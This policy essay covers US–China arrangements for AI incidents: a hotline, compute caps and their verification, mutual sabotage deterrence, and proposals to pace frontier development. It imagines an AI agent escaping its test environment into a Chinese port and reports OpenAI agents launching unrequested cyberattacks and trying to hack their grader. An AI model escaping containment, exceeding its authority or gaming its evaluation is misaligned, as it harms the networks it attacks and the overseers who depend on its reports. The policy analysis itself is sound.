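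The port will probably notice the break-in before the company does, since the company may not look at its logs until Monday. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious network incidents within an hour. The September agreement is between governments and does not require companies to tell anyone. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but an escape that hurt nobody might not qualify. Beijing could therefore know about the break-in for days before Washington learns that an American model was responsible.

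Suppose instead that the company calls the US government on Saturday morning, and an official has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Before the September summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A stalled Chinese port threatens American security only through China's possible reaction, so the official would have to judge the incident from China's point of view. Yuyuan Tantian would include every case in which a model escapes or gets out of control. The published agreement does not specify which test applies.

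In principle, the agreement gives the official a line to call, but nobody has said publicly which office answers it. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, and neither runs a center that monitors for computer attacks around the clock. The official could try the Chinese embassy or the telephone link between the two defense ministries, but a call from the Pentagon about a civilian accident might cause the alarm it was meant to prevent.

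The Chinese official who takes the call then has to decide whether to believe it. Suppose she thinks at first that an accident and an attack are equally likely. She also thinks that the Americans would report 80% of real accidents and would falsely report 20% of their attacks as accidents. The call should then raise her estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to 80%. If she thinks the Americans would claim an accident equally often in both cases, the call should not change her estimate.

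On the same figures, if no call comes, the chance that the incident was an accident falls from 50% to 20%. A channel can therefore make an accident look like an attack, because each country has promised to warn the other and may fail to do so only because a company has not read its logs. The channel works much better if each government also makes its own companies report quickly.

The Americans could make the call more convincing by giving details that an attacker would keep secret, such as the internet addresses the agent is using and the software flaw that let it in, but the agreement does not require them to. The same flaw may exist in American ports, and until someone fixes it there, describing it to Beijing could give Chinese hackers a way in. Since 2021, China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and many American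 experts suspect that Chinese spies use the reports. The Chinese would face a similar problem, because to help the Americans stop the agent, they would have to explain what it had touched and how they had spotted it.

Then the two governments would have to decide what to do. The agent may still be running on computers it has taken over in China or in a third country. Beijing might ask Washington to shut down the company's data center or let Chinese investigators question its engineers, and it might break into the company's network to stop the agent itself. Washington might ask for a day without retaliation. The published agreement does not cover any of these requests, or who pays for the damage. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, a treaty on damage from space objects already existed. Canada made a claim, and Moscow eventually paid half of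 it.

If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American port, Washington would have to decide whether to believe the same story from Beijing. Many American officials would be suspicious from the start. Reuters reported that the day after Shenzhen, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using in attacks. Bessent also described the channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models, but Chinese companies often publish their models' weights. If someone in Brazil downloads a Chinese model that then breaks into an American hospital, the Chinese government may know less about the incident than the hospital does.

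### Soviet and American lines

People most often compare an incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans needed about half a day to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963, and it opened that August. It used teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular imagination, because a written message is harder to misunderstand and gives the reader time to think. Operators at both ends tested it every hour.

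The hotline between Washington and Moscow was most useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, and American carriers sent aircraft toward it. Soviet commanders could have taken those planes for an American entry into the war, so Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the planes were doing. An AI incident channel would likewise let one side explain something alarming before the other draws its own conclusion.

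The hotline could not ensure that either side told the truth. Jimmy Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and Leonid Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had invited the troops in. In 2013, the United States and Russia extended a related link to cover computer incidents. The Obama administration used that link in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election, but Russia continued to deny that it had interfered.

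A September 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. Each also had to notify the other if its warning system detected unidentified objects and this could create the same risk. The September 2026 texts contain nothing similar. A first list of AI incidents that require notification could be just as short, and could include, for example, an agent leaving its test environment and entering a foreign network.

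For years, American and Soviet ships had maneuvered dangerously close to each other, and several had collided. The US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, signed in May 1972 during the summit that produced SALT I, required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and not to aim guns or missiles at its ships in mock attacks. Complaints went through naval attachés, and officers from both navies met every year to review incidents. American officials credited the agreement with a large drop in dangerous encounters. The two fleets crowded the Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war without a serious clash.

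The agreement did not stop deliberate risk-taking. In 1988, Soviet warships rammed two American ships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea. The agreement also dealt with things both navies could see, whereas a port's computers do not show whose agent is inside them or what it was told to do. But the yearly meetings are a useful model for AI. The officers learned to tell a careless captain from a hostile policy by reviewing many small cases, most of which would never have justified a call to a president. Yuyuan Tantian similarly argues that without reports there can be no record of cases, and without that record nobody will learn how the risks change.

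| Channel | When to use it | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | Emergencies, as the leaders judge | Permanent operators, with hourly tests |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Listed events, such as a possible unauthorized detonation | The hotline for urgent messages |
| Incidents at sea agreement, 1972 | Collisions and other incidents between ships or aircraft | Naval attachés and a yearly meeting |
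| US–China AI channel, 2026 | "AI incidents", without a public definition | Not announced |

### Chinese and American lines

Crisis lines between the United States and China have a much worse record. The two countries have held talks on safety at sea since 1998, but these did little good after the 2001 aircraft collision near Hainan. American officials called their Chinese counterparts for hours and got no answer, while the damaged American plane and its crew sat on a Chinese airfield.

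According to ICAS, China suspended much of its contact with the American military, including the safety talks, in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two presidents did not agree to restart military talks until they met at Woodside 15 months later.

An incident that happened in between resembles the port scenario fairly closely. In early February 2023, a large Chinese balloon crossed the United States. After the Pentagon announced this, China said the balloon was a civilian craft for weather research that the wind had blown off course. The Americans called it a spy balloon and shot it down on 4 February. Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. China said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

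U.S. officials had to decide whether the Chinese balloon had entered their airspace by accident, and China's explanation came too late to be very convincing. If China had called before the United States went public, officials might have been more willing to believe that at least the route was unplanned. In June 2023, the Pentagon said the balloon had not collected intelligence while over the United States. But by then Secretary of State Antony Blinken had canceled one trip to Beijing, and the two militaries had gone months without high-level contact.

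The failures had little to do with equipment. The defense ministries had a direct telephone link from 2008, and in 2015 they agreed on how to use it in a crisis. Chinese officers tend to say nothing to foreigners until the leadership has decided what happened. Chinese officials have also long objected that safety rules encourage American ships and planes to keep operating close to China by making it less risky. The United States and the Soviet Union each sent ships near the other's coast, which made it easier for them to agree on rules.

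AI incidents may be more like the Soviet case, since either country's agents could end up in the other's networks. In 2001 and 2023, the American callers wanted something from China, such as the release of a crew or an explanation. A Chinese official would have more reason to answer a call warning that an American agent has escaped, because the warning would be useful to China. The balloon affair suggests that it may be harder to get the government whose technology has strayed to call first.

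The Chinese text from the September summit also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible." ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described this as an agreement to sign a memorandum, with few details. Neither government appears to have announced a signing by early December. The two countries already have a telephone link and rules for using it, so the memorandum will help only if it gets officers to answer calls before their leaders have settled on a version of events.

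### The case for talking

People who have done this kind of work often argue that talks are worth having even when they produce no agreement. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July that dialogue was a matter of "self-preservation" for the United States. Chow reports that she said talks help Americans learn where China is going with AI, how it is getting there and where it has failed.

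Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first crisis. They wrote the post for the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit that works on security risks from new technology. The Chernobyl accident supports their argument. When the reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union told its neighbors nothing until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Governments then took only five months to write a convention on notification, but it came too late for the people already exposed to the fallout. The convention requires a country to give prompt notice of a nuclear accident that could affect others, including when and where it happened.

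Regular talks would also help each government judge whether to believe the other. The call helped the official in the port scenario a lot because she thought the Americans usually reported accidents and seldom lied about attacks. She could only have learned that from earlier calls about smaller matters. EconoTimes quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks cooperation might start with sharing technical information that isn't sensitive. Advice on sealing off a test environment might qualify, since it would make a rival's accidents less likely without making its models much more capable.

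### The doubts

One objection is that the talks will expose secrets. Chu's own argument shows why each side may be guarded. She also asked whether Americans wanted to lose the chance to understand, and perhaps exploit, China's vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to send delegates who listen carefully and say little. Incident reports are more revealing than talks, because an honest report shows what a laboratory's best unreleased model can do and how its safeguards failed, which a competitor would want to know.

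Some in Washington fear that a dialogue could expand beyond what they agreed to. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported talks in September but wrote that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control," as Stan reports. China prefers wider international involvement. Yuyuan Tantian wants more countries to have a voice, and the Chinese delegates in Geneva wanted the UN to take the lead. Neither side would have to concede this point to set up a bilateral warning line, but Kratsios would probably not accept a penalty for failing to report.

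According to The Straits Times, Trump accepted the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He probably accepted the system because it restrains nobody. It can keep an accident from becoming a war, but it does not make escapes rarer, and a government could use it as an excuse for doing nothing else.

China's record of suspending talks is a more practical worry. It broke off talks because of Taiwan in 2022 and 2024, and the AI dialogue is part of a trade process whose truce expires in January. If Trump approves the stalled arms package for Taiwan, Beijing could suspend the AI channel too. The two governments could reduce this risk by having technical staff run the channel and agreeing to keep it open when disputes arise, as Washington and Moscow did with their hotline during the Cold War.

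Most of the missing pieces would require little from either government. Each could name an office that is staffed at night, and together they could agree on three or four kinds of incident to report and practice with an invented one. Neither would have to open up a data center or change a chip rule, so whether they take these steps is a fair test of whether they want the channel to work. Hourly test messages, like those between Washington and Moscow, would quickly show whether anyone was answering.

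## Proposed limits on training advanced AI, and how they would be checked

The United States and China have not agreed to any limit on training advanced AI, and neither government appears to have formally proposed one. The incident channel would let them talk only after something had gone wrong. Several researchers, a former head of Google and the chief executive of Anthropic want to limit what both countries build. Their plans include a treaty that caps training compute, mutual threats of sabotage, and a slowdown that would begin with American companies.

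All of these plans are about superintelligence in the older sense of AI far more capable than people at every mental task, not what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence."

### A cap on training compute

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition governed by a council that would start with only the United States and China. Countries could keep using today's AI models but could not train much stronger ones until researchers had found a way to make them safe, which might take decades.

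The draft measures a training run by its total number of operations. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume it manages 40% of that. In a day it does

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 operations.

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft | Chip-days | Chips needed to finish in 96 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval and monitoring required above this size | 290 | 3 |
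| 10^24 | Banned above this size | 29,000 | 300 |
| 4 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-R1, early 2025) | Banned | 116,000 | 1,200 |
| 10^26 | Banned | 2.9 million | 30,000 |

The ban would therefore apply to a new model trained on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which many people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

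The draft also bans groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the rate above, they would need almost five years to reach 10^24 operations, which is probably long enough for someone to notice. But they would pass the lower threshold in 18 days, so a small laboratory could break the approval rule with equipment it was allowed to own.

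Large data centers pose the opposite problem. Huawei's site at Horinger, with computing power equal to roughly 81,000 H100s, could reach 10^24 operations in under nine hours. Monthly inspections could not stop that. Inspectors would need to be on site permanently or have monitoring equipment there, and Scher and colleagues want both.

### Improving algorithms

A cap on training operations becomes less effective as training methods improve. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to roughly a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would become much easier to train in secret.

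| Years from now | Operations for the same result | Chips needed to finish in 96 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,300 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 370 |

Faster chips would reduce the numbers in the last column further. The decline may also be faster now than when Epoch AI made its estimate, because AI does a growing share of the research. If methods improved tenfold a year, the fall from 30,000 chips to 300 would take only two years.

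Scher and colleagues accept that a cap on compute would not be enough. They would let the council change the thresholds, and they would ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to check. The ban is logical, but it may be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. A better training method is harder to detect than a data center, which needs a power line, because the method may fit on a few pages and can be tested on a handful of chips. Inspectors would have to rely mostly on interviews and informers. The ban would also stop a good deal of useful science, since the same improvement may help both a hospital and a weapons laboratory.

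The draft also acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, and investors would lose money. It says the political will for a treaty probably doesn't exist yet, so it describes stages leading up to the full agreement. By its estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the two countries stopped. The treaty would therefore eventually have to include every country, with sanctions for those that refused.

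### When stopping is in a country's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to work out when states would choose a moratorium out of self-interest. A simplified version shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a country's rival has stopped, and the country is deciding whether to race ahead alone. Success would bring it a gain of V. There is a probability r that it loses control of the AI and suffers a loss of L. Racing pays if

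(1 − r) × V > r × L.

If the risk of catastrophe, r, is 10%, racing is worthwhile unless the catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as victory would be good. If r is 1%, the threshold rises to 99 times. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone therefore has little reason to cheat, even if nobody is watching, but one that considers the danger remote has a strong reason to cheat and will suspect its rival of reasoning the same way.

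Scher and colleagues cite estimates of around 10% for the risk of human extinction. If both presidents believed that figure, a treaty would need much less verification than if they thought the risk was 1%. Neither has said he believes the risk is that high, so negotiators would have to plan for governments that still wanted to win the competition.

### How inspectors could check a limit

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested much of the equipment. A treaty would also need a register of chips and a way to find undeclared sites.

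| Method | What it can detect | What a rival may learn | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips that have gone missing | How many chips a country has and where | Sales records exist, but no shared register |
| Satellite images and power use | Large undeclared data centers | Little that it could not already find out | In use |
| Visits to data centers | Undeclared chips and wiring | Layout, suppliers and perhaps customers | No US–China inspections |
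| Security features in chips | Work that does not match a declaration | Details of the work, if badly designed | Basic features exist, not fit for a treaty |
| Devices on cables and power supplies | Large training runs | Data traffic, unless the device conceals it | Designs and early prototypes |
| Repeating parts of a declared run | False declarations | Code, data and model, without a sealed facility | Research on a small scale |
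| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and sites | Possibly the accuser's sources | In use, but not as part of an AI treaty |

Few factories make the chips, so new ones are easier to register than those already sold. The Center for a New American Security's best guess is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. That many could supply more than 450 secret groups of 300 chips, each able to reach 10^24 operations in about three months, but only four groups of 30,000. A higher threshold is therefore much easier to police, although it permits stronger models.

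Software can help confirm where a chip is. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built an optional tool that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a server. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose response arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the response but cannot speed it up, so only a quick response is good evidence of where the chip is. Huawei's chips would need a similar tool that both governments trusted.

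The satellite methods that worked for Horinger depend on the site being large. A data center with 30,000 H100s draws around 40 megawatts, but one with 300 draws about 0.4 megawatts, not much more than a large supermarket. Satellites would therefore help enforce a training limit of 10^26 operations but do very little to enforce one of 10^24.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. Scher and colleagues would start by distinguishing training from inference, which means running a finished model. Chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging corrections to it. If the model has a trillion numbers, each taking up two bytes, one full exchange is two terabytes. Over a link of one gigabit a second, that takes about four and a half hours, and 10,000 exchanges would take about five years. Inference requires far less traffic between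 groups of chips. A device that slows the links between groups could therefore permit inference while making a large training run impractical.

The limit would need regular revision, because developers can train with less communication. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers trained small language models with about 500 times less communication. If their method worked equally well for a model with a trillion parameters, the five years would shrink to four days. A network tap, which records traffic, could catch such a training run, but the host country would have to trust that the tap did not copy its secrets.

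A country could also declare a training run and let inspectors repeat random parts of it. It would first hand over digital fingerprints of its data, code and intermediate models, so that it could not secretly change them later. If 1% of a run's 100,000 parts were false, inspectors who repeated 300 random parts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false part, while redoing only 0.3% of the work. To protect secrets, they could do this in a sealed building on computers that both sides had examined. But AI chips do not always give the same result twice, because they may add numbers in a different order, so inspectors would need to tell these harmless differences from fraud.

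These checks work only on chips that inspectors know about. A secret data center would evade both the devices and the repeated calculations, leaving only intelligence and informers to detect it. If 200 people worked on a secret project and each had a 1% chance per year of revealing it, the chance of exposure within a year would be 87%. If fear cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the figure would be 18%. Whistleblower programs may therefore be less useful in China, where people may have more to fear, than in the United States, and US officials would notice the imbalance.

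The transparency trade-off that limited Cold War inspections carries an added risk for AI, because an accurate register of data centers would also be a list of targets.

### The threat of sabotage

Without a treaty, each country could still try to stop the other from building superintelligence by threatening to wreck its projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

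The argument starts from the belief that superintelligence could make one country dominant. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* summarizes it as saying that the first country to build superintelligence could use its lead to build still more powerful systems and improve its cyber operations. Its rivals would act before that happened. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how they might begin by secretly spoiling a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks, and finally strike data centers or the power stations that supply them. If both sides expected this response, neither would try to race ahead. The plan also includes keeping advanced chips from terrorists and staying competitive with China.

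States have sabotaged dangerous technology before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These cases are only moderately encouraging. The cyberattacks on Iran destroyed perhaps 1,000 centrifuges, and Iran soon had more. Reuters reported in 2015 that the attempt against North Korea had failed. China and the United States could also retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Germany and Iran did not have.

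Within days, RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the plan in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubting that the threats would be credible. Mazarr later restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A country might also race harder, hoping to become too strong to attack before its rival acted. Each government would watch the other with growing suspicion, producing what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

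*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) also focuses on the difficulty of seeing what a rival is doing. A country inspected under a treaty has agreed to show something, but under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) it has a strong reason to hide its best work, because a rival that sees progress may attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says stability depends on each side having enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to sabotage it.

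Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks, which is a fair answer to anyone who accuses them of wanting war. Countries already have cyber weapons and reasons to use them, whatever RAND recommends. A supporter could add that an attacker need not destroy every data center, since corrupting one important training run might gain several months. But the RAND analysts' doubts about intelligence and thresholds apply to cyberattacks too. The attacker would still have to choose the right run at the right time, and the victim would have to understand which behavior had provoked the attack.

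Cyberattacks may not remain an option either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better security could make AI projects very hard to sabotage secretly. Deterrence would then depend on missile strikes alone and would be dangerously unstable. Good security is otherwise desirable because it keeps criminals from stealing the models.

The United States and China might sabotage each other even if both would prefer to leave each other alone. In a June 2026 RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root modeled the race as a game that the countries play once and found that mutual sabotage was the most likely result. Suppose an attacker loses 1 point by carrying out sabotage and gains 4 by slowing its rival, while the victim loses 5. Each country is then 3 points better off attacking, whatever the other does, but if both attack, each ends up 2 points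 worse off than if neither had. When Root added shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control, cooperation became possible.

Whether leaders would start a war over AI is much less certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives two reasons for doubt: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the two leading countries are both nuclear powers. The first reason should weaken sooner, because presidents now discuss AI at summits and AI has solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for generations.

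The newsletter Import AI concludes from RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* that stronger belief in powerful AI could make an attack more likely. People who want a treaty need leaders to take superintelligence seriously enough to accept inspectors, but a leader who takes it seriously may also consider bombing a data center. Mazarr sees little sign that either government is close to that point. By most accounts, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

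Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would justify an attack. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while each keeps up in AI, improves its intelligence gathering and protects its society against AI-enabled attacks. He admits that promises alone would not be enough because the two countries trust each other so little.

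Mazarr's plan would also make a compute cap harder to check. He wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody could destroy it in a first strike. Treaty inspectors need the chips to be in a few known places, so governments would have to decide whether they feared an attack or cheating more.

### A paced slowdown

A third proposal would let AI development continue, but more slowly. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The letter did not request a particular speed limit. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of ability appears in a country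 or in the world.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei offered a plan that September. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had started to speed up its own development, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed that a group of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

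Amodei's first step was for independent evaluators to work inside each AI company with roughly the same access as employees. Banks in some countries already have government supervisors who work this way. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The United States and other democracies would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, with careful attention to verification. He said the steps did not have to happen in that order.

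In November, Amodei (2026) outlined American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, government power to hold back risky training, and a limit on how fast AI could be used to build more AI. Under that limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. He still opposed a pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wanted Washington to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls."

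Anthropic also delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei wants a law because one company can't do much to slow an industry.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that the AI industry should not police itself under the direction of the company that is currently winning. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it could gain a great deal from rules that slowed its competitors. The November outline partly addresses this objection because it would give the government legal powers, but Anthropic would still have an interest in how Congress writes the details.

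The American public might welcome a slowdown. In an October poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast. But josefely argues that the United States cannot solve the problem by slowing down on its own, because China could catch up.

The hardest objection to pacing is probably that American companies could lose their lead if Chinese companies did not slow down too. American companies lead by 93 days in public models. If they had to wait 75 days before each new generation while Chinese companies continued at full speed, that lead would disappear during the second wait.

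Lifland and colleagues answer that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. If this delayed them half as long as it delayed the Americans, each wait would shorten the American lead by about 37 days, and the lead would last until the third wait. If Parrack is right that the real American advantage is compute, Washington would have even more room to slow down. But Chinese laboratories also make discoveries of their own, and nobody has a good estimate of how much their progress depends on American models.

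An agreement with China could avoid this problem if each side could check it. Evaluators inside companies would see things that counting chips can't show, such as how much of its research a company has handed over to AI. They would also learn the company's most valuable secrets. American companies may accept evaluators from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, but neither government would readily let the other's evaluators in. The two countries might each use their own evaluators and exchange summaries, but each would then have to trust the other's evaluators.

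In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) thinks a pact could work without trust if the two countries agreed on warning signs and enforceable brakes. For example, they could agree to stop certain work if an AI system repeatedly escaped its test environment. Under such a rule, neither country has to give up anything until the warning sign appears. But the company that first sees the sign may also have the most to lose by reporting it.

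### What China would want from a limit

Under the compute cap in the MIRI draft, both countries would face the same limit on new models, so much of the American advantage in training would disappear, although the United States could still run more copies of existing models. Under Amodei's pacing plan, Washington would slow its own companies but keep trying to deny China chips, so China would be accepting restraint while the United States worked to preserve its lead.

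In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect Beijing to reject any deal to limit the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to sharply restrict trade to get China to agree to limits on both countries. The rare-earth dispute suggests that this would be risky, because China can do the same.

Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay support their prediction. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's Commerce Ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI." The ministry treated one executive's personal essay as if it were government policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said it was contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian,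 who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe its technology as deciding national security.

Distrust of Anthropic was not new. After the company published policy proposals in June, Fudan CGAIG, an AI governance center at Fudan University in Shanghai, examined the commercial and political interests behind them. The safety concerns may still be valid, but such suspicions make it harder for an American company to argue for them in Beijing.

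Some American critics think China would gladly accept a slowdown. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that slowing everyone else while China speeds up would benefit Beijing. It also argues that negotiators would be wrong to treat AI as a weapon they can count and cap, because AI is a general technology with many uses. The Chinese response to Amodei does not fit well with the claim that China would gladly accept a slowdown. If Beijing saw an easy way to catch up, its officials could have welcomed the plan and ignored the part about chips. But they may have considered that part too important to ignore.

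Chinese officials seem to have said little in public about a numerical cap on training. Chinese scholars tend to prefer smaller steps. A 2026 publication by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy says that calls for sweeping cooperation "may be unrealistic" and recommends building trust through practical work, citing Cold War hotlines and arms control as precedents.

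There is more common ground on what AI should never do than on how much compute anyone may use. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing, among them Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, signed a statement on "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Amodei's speed limit addresses much the same danger. Negotiators could start with that rule without first deciding how many chips each country may own, though inspectors would still need a way to see how each country's laboratories use AI in their research.

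## What a wider security negotiation would cover, and who opposes one

Even with a ban on AI that improves itself without human approval, the United States and China would still disagree over chips, Taiwan, nuclear weapons and hacking. Some analysts want a wider negotiation that covers all these disputes, because a quarrel over one has repeatedly stopped talks on another. Opponents expect such a negotiation to fail or to produce a deal on China's terms.

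### A plan that RAND published and withdrew

*Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain, 2025) sets out an agenda of this kind. RAND published it in October 2025 and later withdrew it. RAND's page for the report now carries a notice that it "has been withdrawn for further review" but gives no reason. A general RAND notice, *Publication Withdrawn*, mentions only its quality standards or "other reasons." The proposals can be judged on their merits without RAND's backing, but the account of what Chinese leaders want calls for more caution because it depends on how the three researchers read disputed Chinese texts.

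Mazarr and colleagues do not think the rivalry is a misunderstanding. In their view the two countries have conflicting interests, and each believes that the other wants to undermine its power. They look for limited agreements that could hold for roughly five to seven years while the competition goes on. To find them, they asked American and Chinese scholars to write about Taiwan, the South China Sea, and science and technology, and discussed the results with them at a workshop in May 2025. They name six conditions for a stable rivalry:

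1. Officials on both sides accept that they will have to live with the other country.
2. Each side accepts the other's government as legitimate.
3. In each disputed area, the two work out rules and institutions that last for a set period, such as three to five years.
4. Neither develops capabilities meant to undermine the other's defenses in a way that threatens its survival.
5. They share at least a short list of principles for world politics.
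6. They have personal ties, communication links and crisis rules that help relations recover from a shock.

Several of these conditions are attitudes, which no treaty can create. The fourth is the closest to arms control, and Washington might find it the hardest to meet. AI that searches satellite images for missile trucks would both help American forces in a conventional war over Taiwan and threaten the missiles China needs for nuclear retaliation, so the United States could not give up one use without losing the other.

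The second condition leads the researchers to propose that Washington reject "absolute versions of victory" and accept the legitimacy of the Chinese Communist Party. Of their proposals, this is the most likely to anger American critics, and the researchers admit that it would not soon make Beijing less suspicious.

The plan would rule out the most dangerous uses of technology and the harshest attempts to hold the rival back. Washington would say that it does not want to slow China's general economic development. Both governments would promise to curb the theft of intellectual property and to restrict technology only in the most essential fields. Each would also warn that it would respond immediately and proportionately to interference with its laboratories, data centers or chip factories. These warnings are meant to put AI projects off limits, which is close to the opposite of mutual sabotage.

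The two countries would also limit the use of AI in peacetime cyber operations and some gain-of-function research, in which scientists make germs more dangerous to study them. They would turn the Lima statement on nuclear weapons into a formal agreement. For basic science, the researchers suggest a list of fields with little security value in which both governments would encourage joint research for three to five years at a time.

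If relations improve, the two countries could take the bolder step of creating a joint warning center to watch for dangerous AI events and prepare responses. Its staff would include experts from other countries. Because the staff would be permanent, someone would be there to answer a warning at night. Who would do that for the September 2026 incident channel has not been made public. But both governments would have to let foreigners see reports of failures at their own companies.

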